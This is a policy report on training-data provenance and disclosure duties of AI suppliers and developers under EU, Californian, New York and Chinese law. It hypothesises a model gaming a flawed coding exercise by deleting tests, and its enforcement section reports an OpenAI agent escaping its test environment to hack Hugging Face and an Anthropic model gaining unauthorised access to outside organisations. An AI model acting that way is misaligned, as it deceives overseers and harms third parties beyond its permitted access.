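Often only the vendor has a record of training data's provenance, meaning where it came from and on what terms it was obtained, and even the vendor may not have kept one. A developer could read all the documents it bought and still not know who wrote them, whether the authors had agreed, or which rivals had bought the same files. Unlike a smuggled server, which an investigator can trace by its serial number, a text file can be copied without leaving a sign of where it came from. The EU and California now require public summaries of training data, but both put the duty on the developer.

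### Who supplies the data?

| Supplier | What it provides | What the buyer can't tell from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawler, such as Common Crawl | Copies of web pages | Whether each website allowed copying at the time |
| Licensor, such as a news publisher or photo library | Archives of text, images or sound | Whether the individual authors agreed, and who else has a licence |
| Dataset host, such as Hugging Face | Datasets that other people upload | Who uploaded and downloaded them, and whether the stated licence is right |
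| Labelling firm, such as Scale AI or Mercor | Answers, ratings and corrections by people | Who did the work, for what pay and under what instructions |
| Maker of tasks and practice environments | Exercises for reinforcement learning | Known flaws in the marking, and who else trains on them |

Finished training data does not show how much the people who labelled it were paid. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama, a labelling firm, $12.50 an hour for work that included reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The Kenyan workers who did the labelling took home roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 rate also covered its other costs. OpenAI knew that rate from its contract, but the workers' wages were recorded in Sama's payroll.

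A labelling firm also keeps the instructions it gave its workers. If it told them to prefer confident answers, a model trained on their ratings may sound more confident than it should, and a list of the model's data sources would not explain why. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency rules won't produce accountability while such practices and standards stay hidden.

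Practice environments, a newer product, simulate a workplace, such as an online shop or a programmer's computer, where a model attempts tasks and a program marks the results. If the marking program for a coding exercise checks only that no test fails, a model could get full marks by deleting the tests. Every developer that bought the exercise might then end up with a model that cheats this way. The vendor may learn of the flaw from one customer, but it can fix the exercise without telling the others unless its contracts require a warning.

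### What audits of public datasets found

Researchers can audit datasets that are free to download. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) covered 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections, which developers use to fine-tune language models. Legal and AI experts, with some help from software, traced each dataset to its origin and recorded its licence and conditions. The websites hosting the datasets had omitted more than 70 percent of the licences, and over half of those they listed were wrong. A company that relied on these labels could easily train a commercial product on data that its author had allowed only for research.

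The auditors could correct many of the labels because the datasets' creators had published papers or web pages about their data. A private dataset usually has no such paper, so the buyer has to trust the vendor's description. The audit can't show whether private vendors keep better records than public websites do.

Permission also depends on when somebody copied the data. The same initiative's second audit, *Consent in Crisis* (2024), examined the crawling rules of 14,000 websites that supply popular training datasets. Within a year, websites had fully restricted at least 5 percent of the text in C4, a large collection taken from Common Crawl, and at least 28 percent of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A website may therefore have allowed copying in 2022 but refused it in 2024, and nobody can tell which rules applied to a copy without knowing its date.

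Faulty provenance can have much worse consequences than a wrong licence. Developers trained image generators such as Stable Diffusion on LAION-5B, a German non-profit's dataset of links to 5.85 billion captioned images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to child sexual abuse images. Thiel's team selected entries that LAION's software had rated as probably unsafe, compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images, and sent matches to child protection organisations for confirmation. The team found 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts confirmed about 1,000. The true number was probably higher, because many links no longer worked and the fingerprints covered only known images.

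LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version in 2024. But companies that had already downloaded the images still had their copies, and nobody else could know which companies these were, except perhaps the websites that hosted the images.

A buyer would have been very unlikely to discover the problem by looking at samples. About one entry in 1.8 million was a suspected case, so a buyer who checked 10,000 random images would have had roughly a 0.6 percent chance of seeing one. Automated screening can examine every item, but Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that harmful training data can pass a safety screen, which makes it more important to know where the data came from.

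### The breach at Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a security breach in April 2026 that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source software package. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all Mercor customers, so a single attack could have exposed three competing developers.

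Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach there, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). According to the article, the breach may have revealed how these companies train their models. Mercor confirmed the breach, but not that the attackers took any customer's datasets. If they did, Mercor is probably the only firm that could list everyone affected and say what data it held for each.

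Mercor's workers have also sued the company, which faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. Bindley (2026), in *USA*, describes allegations that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. According to the OECD's summary, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), the workers also allege that Mercor broke privacy and labour laws by monitoring them and sharing their data.

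The lawsuits show a risk in asking vendors to keep better records. Inspectors need some information about workers to know who produced a dataset, and attackers could steal it. But names, pay and signed agreements would be enough for most inspections, so a provenance rule wouldn't need to make vendors store facial scans or screenshots.

### The EU's template

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) lists training data among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall, because it added questions about how companies acquire data and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

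The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what developers must include in the training summary that the EU's AI Act requires.

| Source of data | What the developer must publish | Does it have to name the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Large free datasets | Name and link | Yes, in effect |
| Data licensed by rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for text, images, audio or video | No |
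| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Only if publicly known |
| Pages it crawled | Crawler's name, dates, and the top 10 percent of websites by amount of content | The websites, yes |
| Its own users' data | Which services the data came from | Not applicable |
| Output of other AI models | Names of any general-purpose models on the market | Yes, for those models |
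| Data that people labelled or wrote for it | A description in words | No |

Companies such as Mercor and Scale AI would mostly come under the last row, so a developer can comply without mentioning them. The template doesn't mention practice environments. A developer could describe them under "other sources", but might argue that they are software and not data.

A free dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 percent of the free data of its type, such as text or images. At most 33 datasets of each type can qualify, since 34 would add up to more than 100 percent. A developer that used 50 free text datasets of equal size would not have to name any of them, because each would be 2 percent of the total.

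Developers also need to give only a broad range for the size of their training data. For text, the options are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for adopting the organization's categories of data sources but replacing the exact figures the organization had proposed with these ranges.

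The Commission asks for little information about licensed data on the grounds that the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. That reasoning is convincing for a publisher, but not for a freelance journalist whose articles the publisher sold without asking. A regulator trying to find every model trained on a faulty dataset wouldn't learn much from the summary either.

### What developers have published

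OpenAI published its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. The summary reports that OpenAI used more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names Common Crawl and OpenAI's own crawler, GPTBot, but no data vendor or licensor.

When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI added a box marked "other" instead of ticking "yes" or "no", and explained that it has broad partnerships, which may include access to archives. It confirmed that it had obtained private datasets from other third parties, but described them only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Under "other sources", it wrote that it and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals.

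The template calls for a list of the websites that supplied the most crawled content, but OpenAI listed types of website, such as patent repositories and legal resources. It also said its crawling began in about March 2013, almost three years before OpenAI was founded. Outsiders can't tell whether another organisation collected the earliest pages or OpenAI gave the age of the pages instead of the date it copied them.

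The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, grades these summaries. Its researchers and a colleague at Mozilla divided the template into 242 questions in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). They gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 point, weighted the questions by importance, and calculated separate grades for transparency and usefulness. One person scored each summary and another checked the result, so the grades partly reflect their judgement.

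In January 2026 they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The lab's later list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. The lab also lists 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that appear to need a summary but for which it couldn't find one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
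| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Small and non-commercial developers did best, which suggests that large companies could publish more if they wanted to. Large companies do risk more by publishing, because they buy more private data and face more copyright lawsuits. Microsoft's low grade for Phi-4 may be somewhat unfair because Microsoft did not present the document as its official summary. Microsoft answered the form's question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

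The grades mainly measure how well a developer completed the Commission's template, so a developer can get a good grade even if outsiders can't identify its data vendors. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. Bria could therefore get top marks for usefulness without having to name any licensor.

### Can anyone outside check the summaries?

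Website owners can check a few claims. OpenAI publishes the network addresses that GPTBot uses, so an owner can search the site's visitor records for them. A match would show that OpenAI copied a page, but not that it trained a model on it. Common Crawl lets anyone look up which websites are in each of its collections. But it releases new collections regularly, and most developers don't disclose which ones they used, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026).

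In August 2026 the lab also found that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying its users' comments, but the lab found no information in Anthropic's summary that would help test the claim. Mistral did not name its crawler, so website owners couldn't block it by name. xAI's section on removing illegal content did not mention child sexual abuse material, even though Thiel had found such material in LAION-5B.

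Almost no one can check claims about private data. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they crawled a particular website, but this is voluntary and doesn't cover purchased datasets. The AI Office may check that a developer completed the template correctly, but the Commission says it will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The Office would have to ask vendors for sales records to confirm that a developer had disclosed all its purchases, and the template gives vendors no role.

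Whistleblowers might fill some of the gaps. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A vendor's employee could know that a summary was misleading, but one who produces data through an intermediary may not know which developer bought it or which model it helped to train.

### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The law covers systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and applies to companies of any size. The summary must address 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the data were collected, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material (Popular AI, 2026, *Can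 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

AB 2013 seems to require more disclosure about vendors than the EU does, because it covers "sources or owners". But developers have relied on the words "high-level". OpenAI's Californian summary describes broad groups, such as public material, data from partnerships, and information from users and human trainers. It also says the company began collecting data around 2018, five years after the start date in its EU summary. The two documents may define collection differently, but a regulator could reasonably ask OpenAI to explain the difference.

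Other developers were similarly vague. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic came close to describing individual datasets. In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston thought that Anthropic's summary looked like Claude's work and took this as a sign that the company wasn't treating the law seriously, though a summary written by Claude could still be accurate.

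AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state would enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition. A court would still have to decide how detailed the high-level summary required by AB 2013 must be.

### xAI's challenge and the trade-secret objection

xAI sued California in December 2025, just before the law took effect. It argues that AB 2013 is too vague and forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, an argument that companies have also used against reporting rules for minerals. It also calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In xAI's view, forcing it to reveal these secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation.

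On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries probably commercial speech, which US courts protect less strongly than political speech, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Loring (2026) stresses that the ruling did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. One judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remained in force.

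The trade-secret objection has some merit. Even if every page in a dataset is public, a developer may have spent heavily to learn which pages make a model better. xAI argues that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial list of sources. If a vendor's name were disclosed, rivals could also order similar data from that vendor.

CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from a policy group that supports the law, replies that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This reply is strong when the question is whether a dataset contains personal information, but weaker when the secret is how xAI selected and combined its sources. California's more practical answer is that the law requires only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. However, summaries become less useful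 to authors and regulators as the state allows them to be more general.

A confidential report would avoid much of this conflict, as it would for suppliers' other trade secrets. Developers could give the AI Office or California's attorney general a list of their vendors, the datasets they bought and the dates, and officials could check the list with the vendors. This would help authors and the public less, because they couldn't read the list. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues that people need information about AI systems to make informed decisions as consumers and citizens.

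### Does any law bind the vendor?

Neither disclosure law applies to a company that only sells data. The EU's template is for model developers, and AB 2013 covers those who build AI systems for public use or substantially change them. A vendor that also trained its own model would have to publish a summary for that model, but not a list of the datasets it sold to others.

Data vendors are subject to general laws. Under EU data protection law, a company that decides to collect and sell personal data needs a legal basis and normally has to inform the people the data is about, although it can claim an exception if this would take disproportionate effort. Labour law covers the pay of a labelling firm's employees but often gives freelancers less protection. Many places require companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. None of these laws requires vendors to tell an AI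 regulator which developers bought a dataset.

California's rules for data brokers come closest to requiring data vendors to disclose sales of training data. A broker sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship, and must register with the state every year. A 2025 law, SB 361, requires brokers to report whether they have sold such data to, or shared it with, a developer of generative AI in the past year. Officials can use the answer to decide which brokers to question, but it doesn't identify the developer or the dataset. The rule also doesn't cover vendors that sell only code, books or their own workers' answers.

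In 2026, California lawmakers were considering a stricter duty for developers under AB 412, a bill that would make them identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist. This is a serious problem for data that companies have already collected, since a web page may not identify its author and many works have no registered owner. It matters less for facts a vendor can record as it works, such as a page's address, the date of the copy, the licence it was shown, or workers' pay.

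A law could therefore require vendors to record these facts for new datasets, tell buyers the licence and origin, and keep a list of buyers for a regulator. Large firms such as Scale AI could probably do this cheaply. Enforcement would be harder among the hundreds of smaller suppliers, especially those abroad, but developers could refuse data that came without a record, which would give small vendors a commercial reason to keep one even without inspections.

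## What do AI laws require suppliers and developers to tell each other and the state?

The EU's AI Act gives chipmakers, cloud companies and data vendors very few duties towards the state. It mostly relies on developers to get facts from these suppliers. From December 2027, it will require some suppliers to help the companies that build their products into "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring, lending or policing, and safety components of products such as medical devices.

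The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed key parts of the EU AI Act (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The duties of general-purpose model developers were not delayed and have applied since August 2025.

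### Written agreements with suppliers

The company that puts a high-risk system on the market (its "maker") has to manage the system's risks, check its training data and test its accuracy and security. It may need suppliers' help with all of these. The amended Article 25(4), given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, therefore requires a written agreement between the maker and anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for the system. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act.

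Suppose a Spanish company builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It adapts another developer's model, rents computers from a cloud company and buys labelled CVs from a data vendor. It would need to know the model's weaknesses, where the CVs came from and who labelled them, and whether a security breach at the cloud company had affected its tool. The model clearly falls under Article 25(4), and the rented computers probably count as a service. The article doesn't mention datasets, though a regulator could treat them as components. The chipmaker is probably too remote to be covered, because it has no dealings with the Spanish company.

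In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) argues for reading Article 25(4) narrowly, so that only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under it. Each would collect what it needed from its own suppliers. A maker can't sign agreements with suppliers it doesn't know about, although the article mentions only agreements with the maker, which suggests that every supplier should deal with the maker directly. Schnurr gives the example of an AI agent that calls on outside web services while it works. The owner of such a service may not know that it is helping to assess a job applicant.

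Passing facts along the chain is more practical, but the Act doesn't specify what a supplier's own suppliers must tell it. A data vendor that hired a subcontractor to label the CVs would have to require the information in the subcontractor's contract, and might not do so.

Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they had knowingly accepted such a use or advertised their product for it. This could leave a large gap, because a cloud company could add the exclusion to its standard terms and keep serving customers without asking what they were building. Schnurr worries that suppliers facing open-ended demands might refuse to serve makers of useful high-risk systems, such as medical ones. That is plausible for a small software company, but less so for a large cloud company that already answers security questionnaires from banks and hospitals.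 Microsoft and Apple, both CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, because a volunteer who posts code online can't negotiate with everyone who downloads it. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A developer that releases such a model for anyone to download would apparently need a written agreement with each maker of a high-risk system that uses it, even if the two companies have never been in contact. The AI Office can publish template contract terms, which might solve this if developers could attach them to the download.

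The Act also doesn't appear to fine suppliers that refuse to sign an agreement. Its list of fines covers makers, importers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems. If a supplier refused, the maker would have to find another or risk a fine itself.

### What model developers have to document

Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, whatever customers use the models for. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation the article requires for authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information developers must give to companies that build on their models.

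| Fact | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream companies (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and provenance of training data | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | No |
| Training compute and training time | Yes | No |
| Energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Safety tests and their results | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No |
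| Names of compute providers and data vendors | No | No |

The last row matters most for checking the others. The AI Office can learn that training a model took 2.4 × 10^25 operations and 200,000 H100 days, but the European Commission's documentation form has no entry for the company that rented out the machines. To compare those figures with a bill, officials would first have to ask the developer which company it rented from.

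Open-source developers don't have to prepare either set of documents unless their model poses systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The Act presumes systemic risk above a threshold of training operations, so an open-source model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below that threshold, could reach the market without any official record of the energy used to train it.

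The form is part of the voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can use to demonstrate compliance. The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) has three measures: documenting the model, giving the relevant information to those entitled to it, and keeping the documentation accurate and secure. Developers that don't follow the Code have to show the Commission by other adequate means that they comply. Cloud companies and data vendors can't sign the Code as suppliers, since it covers only the duties of model developers.

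### When the data centre won't disclose its energy use

Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 rented H100s for 90 days, and the data centre operator refuses to share its meter readings. Annex XI of the EU AI Act calls for the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption. If the developer doesn't know it, the developer can give a figure based on the computing resources used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page.

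The developer has enough information for that. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, including its memory and fans. The developer is renting 1,250 of these for 2,160 hours, so at full power they would use

1,250 × 10.2 kW × 2,160 h ≈ 27,500 megawatt-hours.

Servers seldom run at full power for months. If they averaged 60 to 90 percent of full power, they used about 16,500 to 24,800 megawatt-hours. Cooling and other overheads multiply this by 1.1 to 1.7, the range Epoch AI allows for, which brings the total to roughly 18,000 to 42,000 megawatt-hours.

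The highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, and most of the uncertainty comes from the overheads. If the operator disclosed only its overhead ratio, say 1.2, the range would narrow to about 20,000 to 30,000. It could do this without revealing anything about its other customers.

The Code also lets a developer enter "N/A" when a supplier withholds critical information, an option Annex XI doesn't mention. The developer in this example could hardly justify that, because it can make a rough estimate. It would have a better case if it had rented custom chips whose maker keeps their power draw secret, or had paid for a training service by the token without learning which machines did the work. Even then, the form doesn't require the supplier's name or proof that the developer requested the figure.

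Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the European Ombudsman in October 2025 that this option violates the Act's binding text and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). His first argument seems right where an estimate is possible, since a voluntary code can't remove a legal duty. The second is too strong, because the AI Office could reject an "N/A" that the developer hasn't justified.

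The Commission had told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*). She closed it in October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims for energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). An ombudsman can't order the Commission to change the Code, and the "N/A" option appears to remain.

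The Commission could settle much of the dispute itself, because Article 53(5) lets it adopt binding rules on how developers measure compute and energy. Those rules could include a standard estimate for data centres that don't share their energy data. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission has ordered a study and consulted companies on measurement methods, and this work might also lead to an energy label for AI. Enlit, an energy industry publisher, reports that the survey focused on whether the necessary data exist and whether companies can get them. But rules under Article 53(5) would cover only how developers do their calculations, so they couldn't force a data centre to hand over its meter readings.

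The rules would also have to define which energy counts. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model", while the form covers only the energy used in training. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) gives the example of Bloomz-7B, a small language model. Training took 51,686 kilowatt-hours, and fine-tuning, the later stage that adapts a model to particular tasks, added 7,571, or about 15 percent. Answering users' questions can eventually take far more energy than training, but for this stage the form includes only the computation needed for a sample task. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) proposes compulsory disclosure of the energy each model consumes in use and of where the computing takes place, and developers would need suppliers' help with both.

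### What data centres report themselves

EU data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use to a European database every year, under the Energy Efficiency Directive rather than the AI Act. About 400 H100s and their servers would reach that level. *Beyond the Energy Efficiency Directive*, from the Observatory on the Environmental Footprint of AI, lists the indicators for electricity, water, reused heat and renewable energy that officials calculate from these reports.

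| | Developer's energy figure | Data centre's report |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Training of one model | All work at one site in a year |
| Location | Anywhere, if the developer sells the model in the EU | EU only |
| Recipient | AI Office and national authorities, on request | European database, every year |
| Published? | No | Only as totals for many sites |

The reports include each site's total electricity use and the part used by computing equipment, so officials can work out the site's overhead ratio, which the developer in the example was missing. The Commission runs the database, and the AI Office is part of the Commission, but it is unclear whether confidentiality rules would let officials use a site's figures to check a developer's estimate.

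The larger problem is that a data centre in Indiana doesn't report to the European database, even if it trains a model that is sold in Europe and so falls under the AI Act. Even for a European site, the annual total doesn't show how much electricity went to each customer. Hale (2026) reports in *The EU will force data centers to disclose how much water* that European data centres could soon have to disclose more about their energy and water use. More detail about each site would help local planners, but a regulator interested in a particular model would need figures for each large customer.

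### Enforcement so far

The AI Office's known requests have gone to developers. It sent requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September 2026, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Mätzler notes that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their additional duties.

Some of the requests followed security incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many developers' models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

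Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Hugging Face presumably had its own records of the intrusion, but the Act doesn't require a supplier to tell the AI Office about an attack by someone else's model.

In September a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The detailed procedure for fines was still a draft in October. Under that draft, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for a fine, to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model developer under the Act by early December.

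Companies that build on a model can now complain to the AI Office if the model's developer gives them inadequate documentation. A developer whose cloud company withholds meter readings has no equivalent remedy under the Act, because withholding them doesn't break any of the Act's rules.

### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish information about each new model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

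The law gives chipmakers, compute providers and data vendors no duties of their own. A cloud company could still voluntarily report an incident to the office, as any member of the public can. But the law's whistleblower protection covers only developers' employees who work on serious safety risks, so a cloud company's technician who reported a concern would have to rely on more general laws for protection.

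New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also places duties on developers, not their suppliers.

US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. Mills reports that it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It is unclear whether the bill would give suppliers any duties. An earlier bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the largest models to submit them to a federal testing programme. The bills that clearly target suppliers, such as the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, are mainly meant to keep American chips from China.

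### China's rules

Chinese law reaches suppliers more often, though mostly indirectly. Under measures from August 2023, when inspectors ask, companies that offer generative AI to the public must explain the source, size and type of their training data and the rules they gave to labellers. Under a national standard in effect since November 2025, they should also have a valid contract for any data they buy, and should not use the data if the seller can't support its promises about origin, quality and safety. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies have good reason to follow it because officials assess public AI services before launch.

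This gives data vendors a stronger commercial reason to keep provenance records than EU or California law does. One weakness is that the developer judges the vendor's evidence and may not want to reject useful data.

China also requires cloud companies to obtain their customers' real identities, under a law against telecom and online fraud that took effect in December 2022. Like India's order, the rule covers accounts of every size and doesn't require a special report on AI training. Officials could use the records to find out who rented a cluster, but the law wasn't written to find risky training runs.

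### Who must tell what to whom?

The table leaves out export rules, public summaries of training data and bills that haven't become law.

| Who | What | To whom | Source and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Compute, energy, data, tests | AI Office and national authorities, on request | EU AI Act, Article 53; in force |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | Abilities, limits, type of data | Companies building on the model | EU AI Act, Article 53; in force |
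| Supplier to a high-risk system | Whatever the maker needs to comply | The system's maker | EU AI Act, Article 25(4); from December 2027 |
| Data centre of 500 kW or more | Energy, water, heat | European database | Energy Efficiency Directive; in force |
| Cloud company or data centre operator | Significant security incidents | National authority, and affected customers where appropriate | EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive; in force |
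| Frontier developer | Safety incidents, model information | California; the public | SB 53; in force |
| Frontier developer | Safety incidents, safety framework | New York; the public | RAISE Act; from January 2027 |
| Public generative AI service | Data sources, labelling rules | Chinese authorities, on request | 2023 measures; in force |
| Data vendor | Evidence of origin and quality | The developer buying the data | Chinese national standard; recommended |
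| Cloud customer | Real identity | Cloud company | Chinese anti-fraud law; in force |

The claim that nearly every safety duty falls on developers is therefore right about the laws on the most powerful models. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules on systemic risk all apply to developers. The claim is too broad for AI law as a whole, because makers and deployers of high-risk systems will have many duties too. It also leaves out suppliers' duties under energy, cybersecurity and anti-fraud laws. Officials in those areas may already hold facts that an AI regulator would want, but they collect them for other purposes and often must keep them confidential.

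### The case for leaving the duties with developers

A supplier often can't judge whether a customer's model is safe. A cloud company sees how many chip-hours the customer uses and a data vendor sees its own files, but neither sees the model's test results. If the law made both responsible for the model's safety, they would have to inspect work that the developer has good reasons to keep private. The cloud company, the data vendor and the developer might also each assume that one of the others had done the important checks.

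Developers can also use contracts to pass their duties on to suppliers. They currently have less reason to do this for energy use, because they may be able to enter "N/A" without having asked for the figure. If the AI Office stopped accepting "N/A" for energy, a developer spending $100 million on rented compute would ask for meter readings before signing, and most operators would probably agree. Under this approach, lawmakers wouldn't have to decide in advance which facts each supplier should provide, and suppliers with no frontier customers would have no new paperwork.

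This argument is strong for facts that an honest developer needs, but weaker for small developers, which have little bargaining power. It fails when the developer is hiding something, because a contract sends the supplier's figures to the developer and not to the state, and Article 91 doesn't let the Commission demand those figures from the cloud provider.

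## Have public reports on distant suppliers worked in other industries?

The United States has tested for more than a decade whether large companies can learn about distant suppliers by asking questions down the supply chain. Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law makes companies that file reports with the US stock market regulator ask where their tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold came from, and publish what they learn. Congress wanted to reduce the income of armed groups that tax miners and sometimes control mines in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. All four metals go into electronics. Tantalum, which comes from coltan ore, is used in capacitors, which store electric charge in phones and computers.

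### What companies have to ask

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued the detailed rule in 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014. *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains the steps. A company first works out whether its products need any of the four metals. If so, it makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a standard questionnaire. If the answers suggest that the metal may have come from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries, and not from scrap, the company must investigate the metal's source and route and publish a longer report.

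The law doesn't forbid any purchase. A company that learns it has helped fund an armed group only has to report this, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

### Could companies trace their metal?

Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, found that nearly 80 percent of about 1,300 companies could not at first determine the country of origin of their minerals, and only about 1 percent could confidently call their products conflict-free. Sarfaty (2015), in *Shining Light on Global Supply Chains*, judged that about 7 percent of companies had reported strong due diligence.

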